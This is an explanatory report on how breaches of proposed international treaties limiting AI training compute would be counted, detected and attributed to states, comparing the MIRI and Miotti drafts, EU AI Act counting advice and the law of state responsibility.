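# How violations are defined and detected in international agreements on AI training compute

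## What a limit on training compute is, and what a verifier checks

An international agreement on AI training compute would require states to limit, or at least declare, the computation that they and their companies use to train AI models. In this field, "compute" means both that computation and the hardware that performs it. No such agreement exists, but researchers have written several drafts since 2023, some with numbered articles. These drafts are specific enough to raise the usual arms control questions of which acts would break the agreement and whether an inspector could detect them.

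### Training, FLOP and the compute formula

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Training is the automated process that sets these parameters. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Using a finished model to answer questions is called inference. It does not change the parameters, and limits on training compute do not apply to it.

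The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure an amount and FLOP/s a rate, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The total for a training run follows from four quantities:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

"Chips" is the number of AI chips working on the run. "Peak FLOP/s" is one chip's maximum calculation rate. For Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their reference chip, it is 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. "Utilisation" is the share of that peak the run achieves, which is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs. "Seconds" is how long the chips work on the run.

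So 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation perform about 5 × 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The same calculation gives the following times for other clusters and totals.

| H100s at 50% utilisation | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 8 months |
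| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

A verifier can use the formula as a list of things to check. Inspectors can count chips and look up their peak rate. Logs and power records may show how long the chips ran and, less exactly, how hard. But the result covers everything the chips computed, and a training limit applies to only part of that. Mark Daley, writing in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The verifier therefore has to subtract the known uses from the total. The remainder is unaccounted compute, which may or may not include a forbidden training run.

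### Why the drafts limit compute

The drafters are worried about capability, but they limit training compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer has to decide how many chips to reserve and for how long, so an estimate of the total compute is available before training starts, and a state can demand to see it.

The hardware is also scarce and hard to replace. MIRI's *Summary* is a short version of the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. It describes a supply bottleneck in which Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, using machines that come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Very few private individuals own hardware on that scale, so a rule about large clusters can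 leave almost everyone unaffected.

The weak point of a compute limit is that compute doesn't measure capability directly, so an inspector could confirm that a state had kept to the limit and still not know whether it had built a dangerous model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, acknowledges in the treaty text that the thresholds are "imperfect proxies" for what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so Miotti would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and expects them to fall. Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict research into more efficient training methods. They concede that a new kind of AI that needed fewer chips would make enforcement substantially harder.

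### Three forms of obligation

The simplest obligation is a ban on AI systems trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP. Miotti's draft sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a lower "Danger Threshold" at 10^21. Between the two, each state must regulate its own developers, for instance through outside audits and information security rules. Above the Moratorium Threshold, it must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems.

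Scher and colleagues would also ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, and they set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of a model after its main run. Any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, so a state could keep its existing models but could not improve them by much. The agreement's technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes the exception. The head of that body may also change the thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

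According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The number has almost certainly grown since. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in both drafts is therefore less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Taken literally, Miotti's wording would require states to outlaw all of these models on the day the treaty took effect.

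A limit so far below the frontier helps inspectors because a state would have to exceed it tenfold to train even a rival to GPT-4 by the same methods, and a tenfold excess is easier to notice than one of a few per cent. Progress in algorithms reduces that margin.

A second form of obligation requires approval before training, which the MIRI draft applies to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state must first report the run to the technical body and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train any model without telling anyone.

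Daley's reference case illustrates a duty to declare and accept monitoring. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must announce in advance any training run above a specified size, and may carry it out only under monitoring. Both sides can still build models of any size, but each gets warning of the other's progress. Daley thinks this agreement is weaker than a cap but more plausible, at least while neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A country in the lead that did expect this would have little reason to sign.

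The verifier's job depends on the form of the obligation. Under a ban with few exceptions, any training on thousands of chips is suspicious. Under a duty to declare, large runs are routine, and the verifier has to match each one to a declaration and then check that the declaration was true. The approval rule is closer to the ban, since inspectors have already seen the code and each lawful run has a signed document.

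Some proposals restrict chip production instead of counting FLOP. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 working paper in which more than two dozen researchers propose that, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. A verifier would look mainly at chip designs and factories, but would also need to watch the training-capable chips already in data centres.

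### From declaration to response

Verification starts with declarations. In the MIRI draft, states must gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (a measure of capacity that lets inspectors compare different chips) into declared sites that the technical body monitors. Scher and colleagues chose the cut-off so that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would be infeasibly slow. This works for the 10^24 FLOP ban, because sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach that limit. It works less well for the lower thresholds. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in about two weeks, and would break the post-training ban in roughly five months. For violations of that size, the draft has to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the honesty of governments.

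Next, inspectors and instruments at the declared sites monitor what the chips are doing, while states watch each other with satellites and other intelligence. In Daley's version, laboratories and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat compares these with chip inventories. These checks may reveal an anomaly, such as a site that has drawn more power than its declared work explains, or a missing shipment of chips. An anomaly is not yet a violation, and the usual next step is to ask the state about it. The MIRI draft gives the state five days to answer an inquiry and lets parties request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site they suspect. Daley's secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions.

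Five days is long enough for a large site to break the limit. On the figures above, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 threshold for the ban in half that time. A verifier who waits for anomalies will often learn of a violation only after the run is over, which is a good reason to have inspectors on site before it starts.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council decides under the MIRI draft whether a violation took place. The Council at first consists of the United States and China. Once it has confirmed a violation, it may order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which in the extreme case include cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Miotti's draft is much less detailed.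 Under it, states report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and promise to negotiate about an agency that could enforce the treaty.

These stages involve both a question of fact, such as whether the chips at a certain site performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training last spring, and the legal question of whether the state broke the agreement. Engineers can in principle answer the first, but it doesn't settle the second. Under the MIRI draft, a state must not "permit" such a run and must halt and report any that it discovers, so if a company did the training in secret, whether the state is in breach depends on what the government knew and did. A state can also be in breach without any training, for example if it keeps 50 H100s in an undeclared building and nobody ever switches them on. A breach may be too minor to release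 the other parties from their obligations, because treaty law generally requires a "material" breach for that.

Under the MIRI draft, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A measurement of computation is therefore enough to establish the state's intent for legal purposes, and the accuser does not have to prove a motive. This also makes a mistaken measurement more serious, because the permitted responses extend to military force.

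### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty limits training compute or requires states to declare it, and neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed one. In September 2026, however, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The American statement calls the subject "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement calls it "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

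On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, listed what he expected from the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026): an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and the incident channel. He did not mention limits on training in the remarks it reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)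 reported a broader understanding on AI safety, which remains unconfirmed. There appears to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue since. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) noted that, in early December, the two presidents' fourth meeting this year was days away.

Trump's stated position leaves little room for a compute treaty. VOA reports that at Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even people in the industry who want to slow down mostly propose something other than a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for American legislation to pace frontier AI, though he also supports coordination with China. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that he names a compute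 cap as one option for such a law but prefers rules based on what a model can do.

MIRI expects any agreement to come in steps, which give a rough idea of how much remains to be done. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose some of their hardware and capabilities, and notify each other of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September resembles part of the second step. Neither government has published a commitment to give notice of a training run, the minimum that Daley's reference case would require.

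## When a training run exceeds the limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP has no fixed meaning until the parties agree on what to count. Two engineers working from the same accurate logs could get totals that differ several-fold, for instance because only one of them includes the compute used when a model generates its own training examples. If the limit falls between the two totals, the engineers will also disagree about whether a state has violated the agreement.

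The draft treaties contain few rules for counting training compute, but work on European law has produced a more detailed set. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose rules for measuring this amount. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's research service, so their rules are advice, not the Commission's position.

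If a counting mistake puts a model above the EU AI Act's compute threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing. Under a treaty, the same mistake would lead to a state being accused of cheating. A counting rule that is good enough for the AI Act may therefore be too loose for an arms control agreement.

### Limits on runs and limits on models

The MIRI draft applies its limit to the training run, which Article II defines as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The article's examples include pre-training (the first and usually largest round, on a large and varied dataset), fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The AI Act and Miotti instead apply their thresholds to the model, and Miotti's refer to the compute "required to develop"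 an AI system.

The choice affects how failed runs are counted. Suppose a developer trains a model three times with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each and deletes the first two attempts. Under the MIRI draft, these are three separate runs, each below the ban's threshold. Erben and colleagues would count 5 × 10^23, because they exclude discarded branches. They argue that a failed experiment, like earlier research, contributes to general knowledge rather than directly to the final model. Miotti's wording could support a total of 1.5 × 10^24, since the developer arguably needed the failures to get the last attempt right.

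Suppose a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP fails and the developer deletes the resulting model. Under the MIRI draft, the run itself is the offence, so deleting the model doesn't undo it. The European approach counts deployed models, so it would not count this run. A treaty meant to stop dangerous training needs the MIRI rule, because otherwise a state could delete the model after an inspector discovered the run and claim that the run had failed.

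The MIRI definition is less clear about large-scale hyperparameter searches, which it also lists as training. In such a search, a developer trains many trial models to find the best settings. A search with 200 trials of 10^22 FLOP each is lawful if each trial counts as its own run, but illegal if the whole search counts as one run, because the trials total 2 × 10^24 FLOP even though no single model came near the limit. Counting the search as one run fits the text better, because the article lists the search itself as an example of a training run.

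Crashes raise a smaller problem of the same kind. When a run fails and resumes from a saved copy, Erben and colleagues' reasoning implies that computation done before the copy was saved counts toward the limit, since the final parameters depend on it, and that computation lost after that point does not. That seems fair, but subtracting the lost computation relies on the developer's own records, because the chips' activity shows only the total.

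### Training data, teachers and self-play

Developers also use computation to produce training data. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would exclude computation whose output another developer could reuse, such as a dataset that a different model wrote. They argue that, in practice, it is hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model generated, or which model generated them. They concede that a recital of the AI Act lists generating such "synthetic data" among the activities that improve a model before deployment, which suggests that it should count.

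The MIRI draft also appears to leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total, since a model's parameters don't change while it generates text. The draft controls the practice through its list of approved techniques, which also covers methods of generating data.

Distillation is harder to classify. A large "teacher" model processes text, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's computation during the student's training but not the computation that originally trained the teacher. By their rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token (a short piece of text) and about 6 to learn from it. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it performs 20 operations for every 6 of the student's. A student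 run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP then requires about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP from the teacher. Counting the teacher's computation puts the run at more than twice a 10^24 FLOP limit, rather than half of it.

The developer may be able to choose which of these totals applies. If the teacher processes a fixed text in advance and stores the results, the results don't depend on the student's state, and another developer could reuse them. The compute used to produce them would then seem to fall outside the count under the study's test. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems they have not solved.

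The choice of what to count can matter far more for reinforcement learning. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. Each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and only 10^11 to learn from, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues include the generated moves because they were tailored to the program's strength at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. The MIRI definition mentions "iterative self-play", which suggests that it includes them too, but a state could still argue that only the parameter updates "optimize" anything.

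The gap is smaller for language models, though large enough to matter. If a model generates four answers for every one it learns from, generation takes 8 operations per parameter and learning takes 6, so excluding generation would cut the count by more than half.

### Two methods of counting

An engineer can estimate the size of a run from the chips, their utilisation and their running time. The alternative is to estimate it from the model:

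FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the rule of thumb above. Processing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The formula is crude but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed calculation.

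In 23 cases where Erben and colleagues could compare the two methods, their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study proposes averaging the two results, but its main text prescribes the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters for most purposes, but it can matter near a hard limit. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^23 and the other 1.19 × 10^24, the geometric mean is just above 10^24 and the harmonic mean just below. A treaty would have to specify which mean to use, regardless of how much measurement error a verifier can accept.

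Counting compute from the chips suits inspectors better because it doesn't require knowing the model's design or the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely. But it covers everything the chips did and can't separate one technique from another when both run on the same chip. Each exclusion in the counting rules (discarded branches, synthetic data) therefore makes inspectors rely more on the developer's account. This is a good argument for a treaty that counts nearly everything, even if the total is a less accurate measure of capability.

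### Number formats

AI chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the bits makes each number less exact but typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Under Article II of the MIRI draft, a party counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, "whichever is higher". The article has no conversion table for operations, but its measure of chip capacity multiplies speed by the number of bits. If the same scaling applies, one 32-bit operation counts as two and one 8-bit operation still counts as one.

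Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. This definition makes more sense if other formats are converted into 32-bit equivalents, because 16-bit training is the industry standard and counting only 32-bit operations would leave out most of the arithmetic in a modern run. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, because a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The table applies these rules to a run of 8 × 10^23 operations, assuming conversion by number of bits.

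| Format of the run | Scher and colleagues | Miotti, converted | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.6 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit | 8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit | 8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |

The two draft treaties both ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but their limits differ in practice because they count operations in different number formats differently. A run of 3 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit format would be three times the MIRI limit but within Miotti's. The MIRI rule is safer because it counts 8-bit operations in full, and using that format reduces performance only slightly. Its heavier weighting of 32-bit operations is harder to justify, though it would affect few large developers.

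The definition is harder to apply to formats below 8 bits. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of one-bit values, which are arguably not floating-point operations. A treaty that counts only FLOP could miss almost all of the computation in such a run. MIRI's phrase "total operations" probably covers these additions, but the term being defined is still "floating-point operation."

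The smallest cluster that a state must declare under the MIRI draft is just above 16 H100s. Number format also affects how soon a cluster of that size reaches the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, sixteen chips perform 1.58 × 10^16 per second and would reach the threshold in 7.3 days at full rate. No real run achieves that rate, and at 40% utilisation it takes about 18 days. Scher and colleagues also give 7.3 days in their notes, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it. On those assumptions the cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, half the time it would need in 16-bit format at the same utilisation.

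Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Across that range, the 16 chips would take 12 to 36 days in 16-bit format and half as long in 8-bit. Developers have to report before the run begins, so a developer near the threshold has to decide whether to report based on a forecast.

### Several sites, one run

Under the MIRI definition, a process that optimises one model's parameters is a single run wherever it takes place. Location does matter for the duty to declare hardware. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s that meets one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building are therefore covered, but two are not because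 they only equal the 16-chip threshold.

A company could put 16 H100s in each of ten rented offices and connect the offices by links under 25 gigabits per second. At 50% utilisation, which is optimistic with such slow links, the 160 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training, in about 15 days. The first and second conditions would not apply. The third would apply only once the chips shared a job, and an inspector who counted chips and measured cables beforehand could not tell that they would. The MIRI draft also forbids states from splitting up clusters to escape the definition and from rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

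*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them, however many locations they occupy. The paper is concerned with thousands of chips, but applied to the smaller case, its control test would cover the company before it started training. A treaty could use both tests, because the control test would miss ten companies with one office each that had agreed to cooperate, while the MIRI wording would cover them as soon as they began training.

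### Later training of an existing model

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which it defines as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". It does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit.

If a base run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP is followed by three post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, all in 16-bit format, the total is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, although no single run exceeds its limit.

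| Rule | Count | Result against a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, each run separate | 8 × 10^23, then 9 × 10^22 three times | Within both limits |
| Scher and colleagues, all training as one process | 1.07 × 10^24 | Over |
| Miotti, operations taken one for one | 1.07 × 10^24 | Over |
| Miotti, converted to 32-bit | 5.4 × 10^23 | Within |
| Erben and colleagues, cumulative | 1.07 × 10^24 | Over |

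The first line is the natural reading of the MIRI text, because a separate limit for post-training would make little sense if everything merged into one process. The safeguard is then the approval rule. All four runs lie between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors must approve each one and could refuse the last. But the commentary beside the article contradicts this rule and describes runs of this size as needing a report but no approval. If the commentary were right, nothing would stop the developer. The developer could avoid even the report by splitting the same 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training into 28 runs of less than 10^22 FLOP each.

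The separate limit also produces odd results for new models. A developer who spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on post-training breaks the rule with a total of 4 × 10^23, while one who spends 9.9 × 10^23 on pre-training alone does not. Developers therefore benefit if they can present post-training as part of pre-training. The definition of pre-training leaves room for this because it includes reinforcement learning done before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". According to their notes, Scher and colleagues meant the lower limit for models that predate the agreement, but the text applies it to all models.

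Cumulative counting solves the problem of splitting, but Erben and colleagues' version is too forgiving for a ban. To reduce paperwork, they would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. The three post-training runs in the example make up 25%, so they count. If the example instead had a base run of 9 × 10^23 and two post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 each, the total would be slightly higher, at 1.08 × 10^24, but the later runs would make up only 17% of it. The developer could then leave them out and report a lawful model. Erben and colleagues accept this because they are thinking of thresholds a factor of ten apart. They also don't settle when a modified model becomes a new one, which a treaty would need to do to establish where a cumulative count begins.

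Combined models raise a similar difficulty. A developer might train ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and join them as specialist parts of a larger one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of the total of 9 × 10^24. They admit that this rule could help developers hide computation, but see no evidence yet that anyone does so. A treaty ban would give developers a much stronger incentive to hide it, so counting the total looks like the better default.

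Other proposals set their limits far above the example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four, with bans that start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. One of the two that start at 10^27, *A Narrow Path* (2025), sets no compute limit for post-training and instead requires a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities. This avoids having to add up the compute from separate runs, but somebody has to test the model before and after each modification.

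### Reinforcement learning and inference

A more basic objection is that compute limits measure the wrong thing. They rest on the observation that models trained with more computation are more capable, but Erben and colleagues report that this relationship has weakened. They estimate that the main fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much computation as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, post-training took roughly 20% of the total and brought disproportionately large gains. Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected this shift a year earlier.

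Some improvements need very little compute compared with the amounts a treaty regulates. One round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that a grader rated highly, raised the average score of a 405-billion-parameter model from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the amount at which the MIRI draft requires a report.

Inference is an even bigger gap. Models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when they use more computation for each one, and a training limit doesn't cover that computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could undermine their agreement. They say governments would have to control inference too once a model can cause catastrophic harm through it.

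The evidence on reasoning models is thin, because when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, only DeepSeek had published details of how it divided its computation. Erben and colleagues think large-scale pre-training is still necessary for the later gains. Small models can learn to do well on a particular mathematics test, but they seem less flexible than large ones.

If that is right, low limits are a reasonable response. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If this was 80% of R1's total, post-training took the other 20%, or about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than seven times the MIRI draft's limit. The draft would therefore have forbidden both R1's post-training and the training of its base model. The lower limit for post-training is needed because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP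 by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them and train them further.

Low limits become harder to maintain over time. Algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit would have to fall tenfold in roughly two years to keep its effect. A lower limit can be broken at a smaller site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100s.

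A second response is to count compute cumulatively. This works well for reinforcement learning, as long as the count includes the compute a model uses to generate answers for its own training. It does not cover inference after training ends.

Limits on clusters come closer to that, because a cap on speed applies whatever the chips are doing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster at the cap would need more than six years to reach the plan's training limit of 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires monitoring above 16 H100s but does not cap the size of declared clusters. Even a strict cap would restrain inference less than training, because operators can far more easily split inference across many smaller sites.

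## Breach and material breach in treaty law

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a company in Nevada trains a model with 3 × 10^24, and all the parties accept this count. They may still disagree about whether the United States has broken the treaty, because treaties bind states, not companies. The law of state responsibility governs that question. If the United States has committed a breach, the parties may also disagree about whether the others can now ignore the limit. The law of treaties governs this second question, and under it most breaches leave the treaty in force.

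### What makes a breach

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. The UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments in December 2001 and left open whether they should become a treaty, according to Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*. The articles are therefore not binding in themselves, but international courts often rely on them as a statement of custom, the unwritten law that states make through their general practice.

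Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct, which can be an omission, breaches an obligation in force for it at the time. Neither harm nor bad intent is necessary unless the obligation requires them. A government is in breach if its clerk leaves a cluster of chips off a declaration, even if nobody meant to hide the cluster and no other country was harmed. Domestic law does not excuse a breach. If an American court ruled that the Constitution protected a company's right to train a model, the United States could still be in breach of a treaty that forbade the training.

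The wording of the ban affects how long a breach lasts. The International Law Commission treats a breach as continuing only while the wrongful conduct itself goes on, even if its effects last much longer. The MIRI draft forbids the training run, so a breach of that ban probably ends when the training does. Miotti's draft also forbids possession of the model, so a state would remain in breach for as long as it let anyone keep a copy. Some remedies can only require a state to stop its wrongful conduct, so they are no help against a training run that has already finished.

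A cumulative limit makes it harder to say when a breach began. If an obligation concerns a series of acts as a whole, Article 15 dates the breach from the first act once the series becomes wrongful. The Commission's examples include genocide, apartheid and systematic trade discrimination, so a court might not apply the article to compute limits. If it did, a state that let a developer pass a cumulative limit on its fifth training run would have been in breach since the first run, even though the total stayed lawful until the fifth.

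### When a company's run is the state's own act

The conduct of a state's organs, including its army, provincial governments and courts, counts as the state's own, but the conduct of private persons normally does not. A military laboratory that trains a forbidden model therefore puts the state in breach, even if the laboratory disobeyed orders from the capital.

When a company exercises governmental powers, Article 5 attributes what it does in that role to the state. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Article 5 covers the company's use of those powers but not its ticket sales. Training a commercial model looks much more like selling tickets. A private firm that certified other companies' compute records under a public mandate would be closer to the railway company using its police powers.

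The harder cases fall under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the contras, the rebels whom the United States armed and financed in Nicaragua. The Court held that heavy subsidies and even general control did not make all the contras' acts attributable to the United States. Their violations would be attributable only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission points out that the tribunal was trying an individual for crimes, which raised a different legal question.

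Under the Nicaragua standard, a developer's training runs are not attributable to a government merely because it provides cheap electricity, tax relief and chips. If a defence ministry orders a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the run is attributable to the state, because the ministry gave instructions for the conduct that the treaty forbids. The answer is less clear if the ministry orders only a good translation model and the company exceeds the limit on its own initiative. A state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its government does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But the ministry would have a weak case for relying on this rule if it had set a target that no lawful run could reach.

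The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. In one case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A training run by a Chinese state-owned laboratory would therefore not automatically be China's act. The accuser would need evidence of what officials had told the laboratory to do, which chip counts and power records don't provide.

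A state can also become responsible for conduct after it has begun. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial seizure was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Article 11 requires the state to adopt the conduct as its own, so praise alone isn't enough. A government that found an illegal model and gave it to its intelligence service instead of deleting it might well meet that test.

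### When the state fails to prevent a run

If the training run is purely private, the state may still be in breach for failing to stop it. Iran was responsible even in the first days of the embassy occupation because its authorities had failed to protect the building. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn foreign ships.

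How much a state must do depends on the wording of the treaty. The International Law Commission says that duties of prevention usually require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures, but not to guarantee that the event will not happen. The parties can agree to a stricter duty. The table applies five possible wordings to a case in which a company hides a forbidden training run from a government with sound laws and a competent inspectorate.

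| The state's duty | What an accuser has to show | Breach in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| "shall not conduct" | The run was the state's own act | No |
| "shall prohibit" | The state lacked a proper ban or did not enforce it | No |
| "shall take all reasonable measures to prevent" | The state could reasonably have done more | No |
| "shall not permit" | Read strictly, that the run took place; read leniently, that the state knew or should have known of it | Disputed |
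| "shall ensure that no one conducts" | The run took place under the state's jurisdiction | Yes |

Miotti's draft uses "prohibit", while the MIRI draft uses "shall not permit". If "shall not permit" imposes an absolute duty, a forbidden run is itself proof of a breach. But in ordinary English, a state can hardly permit a run it doesn't know about. The MIRI draft also requires a state to halt and report any forbidden run it discovers, which suggests that the drafters expected some runs to take place without the state's permission. The lenient reading, under which a state must know about a run to be in breach, therefore seems slightly better, although a drafter who wanted an absolute duty could easily have chosen the same wording.

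An absolute duty is much easier to verify than a duty of diligence. Under a duty of diligence, engineers could prove that a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP took place without settling whether there was a breach, because that would depend on budgets, inspection schedules and what an official read in an email. A duty of diligence also gives a government a reason not to look too closely. But under an absolute duty, one dishonest company can put a careful government in breach of the treaty's central rule.

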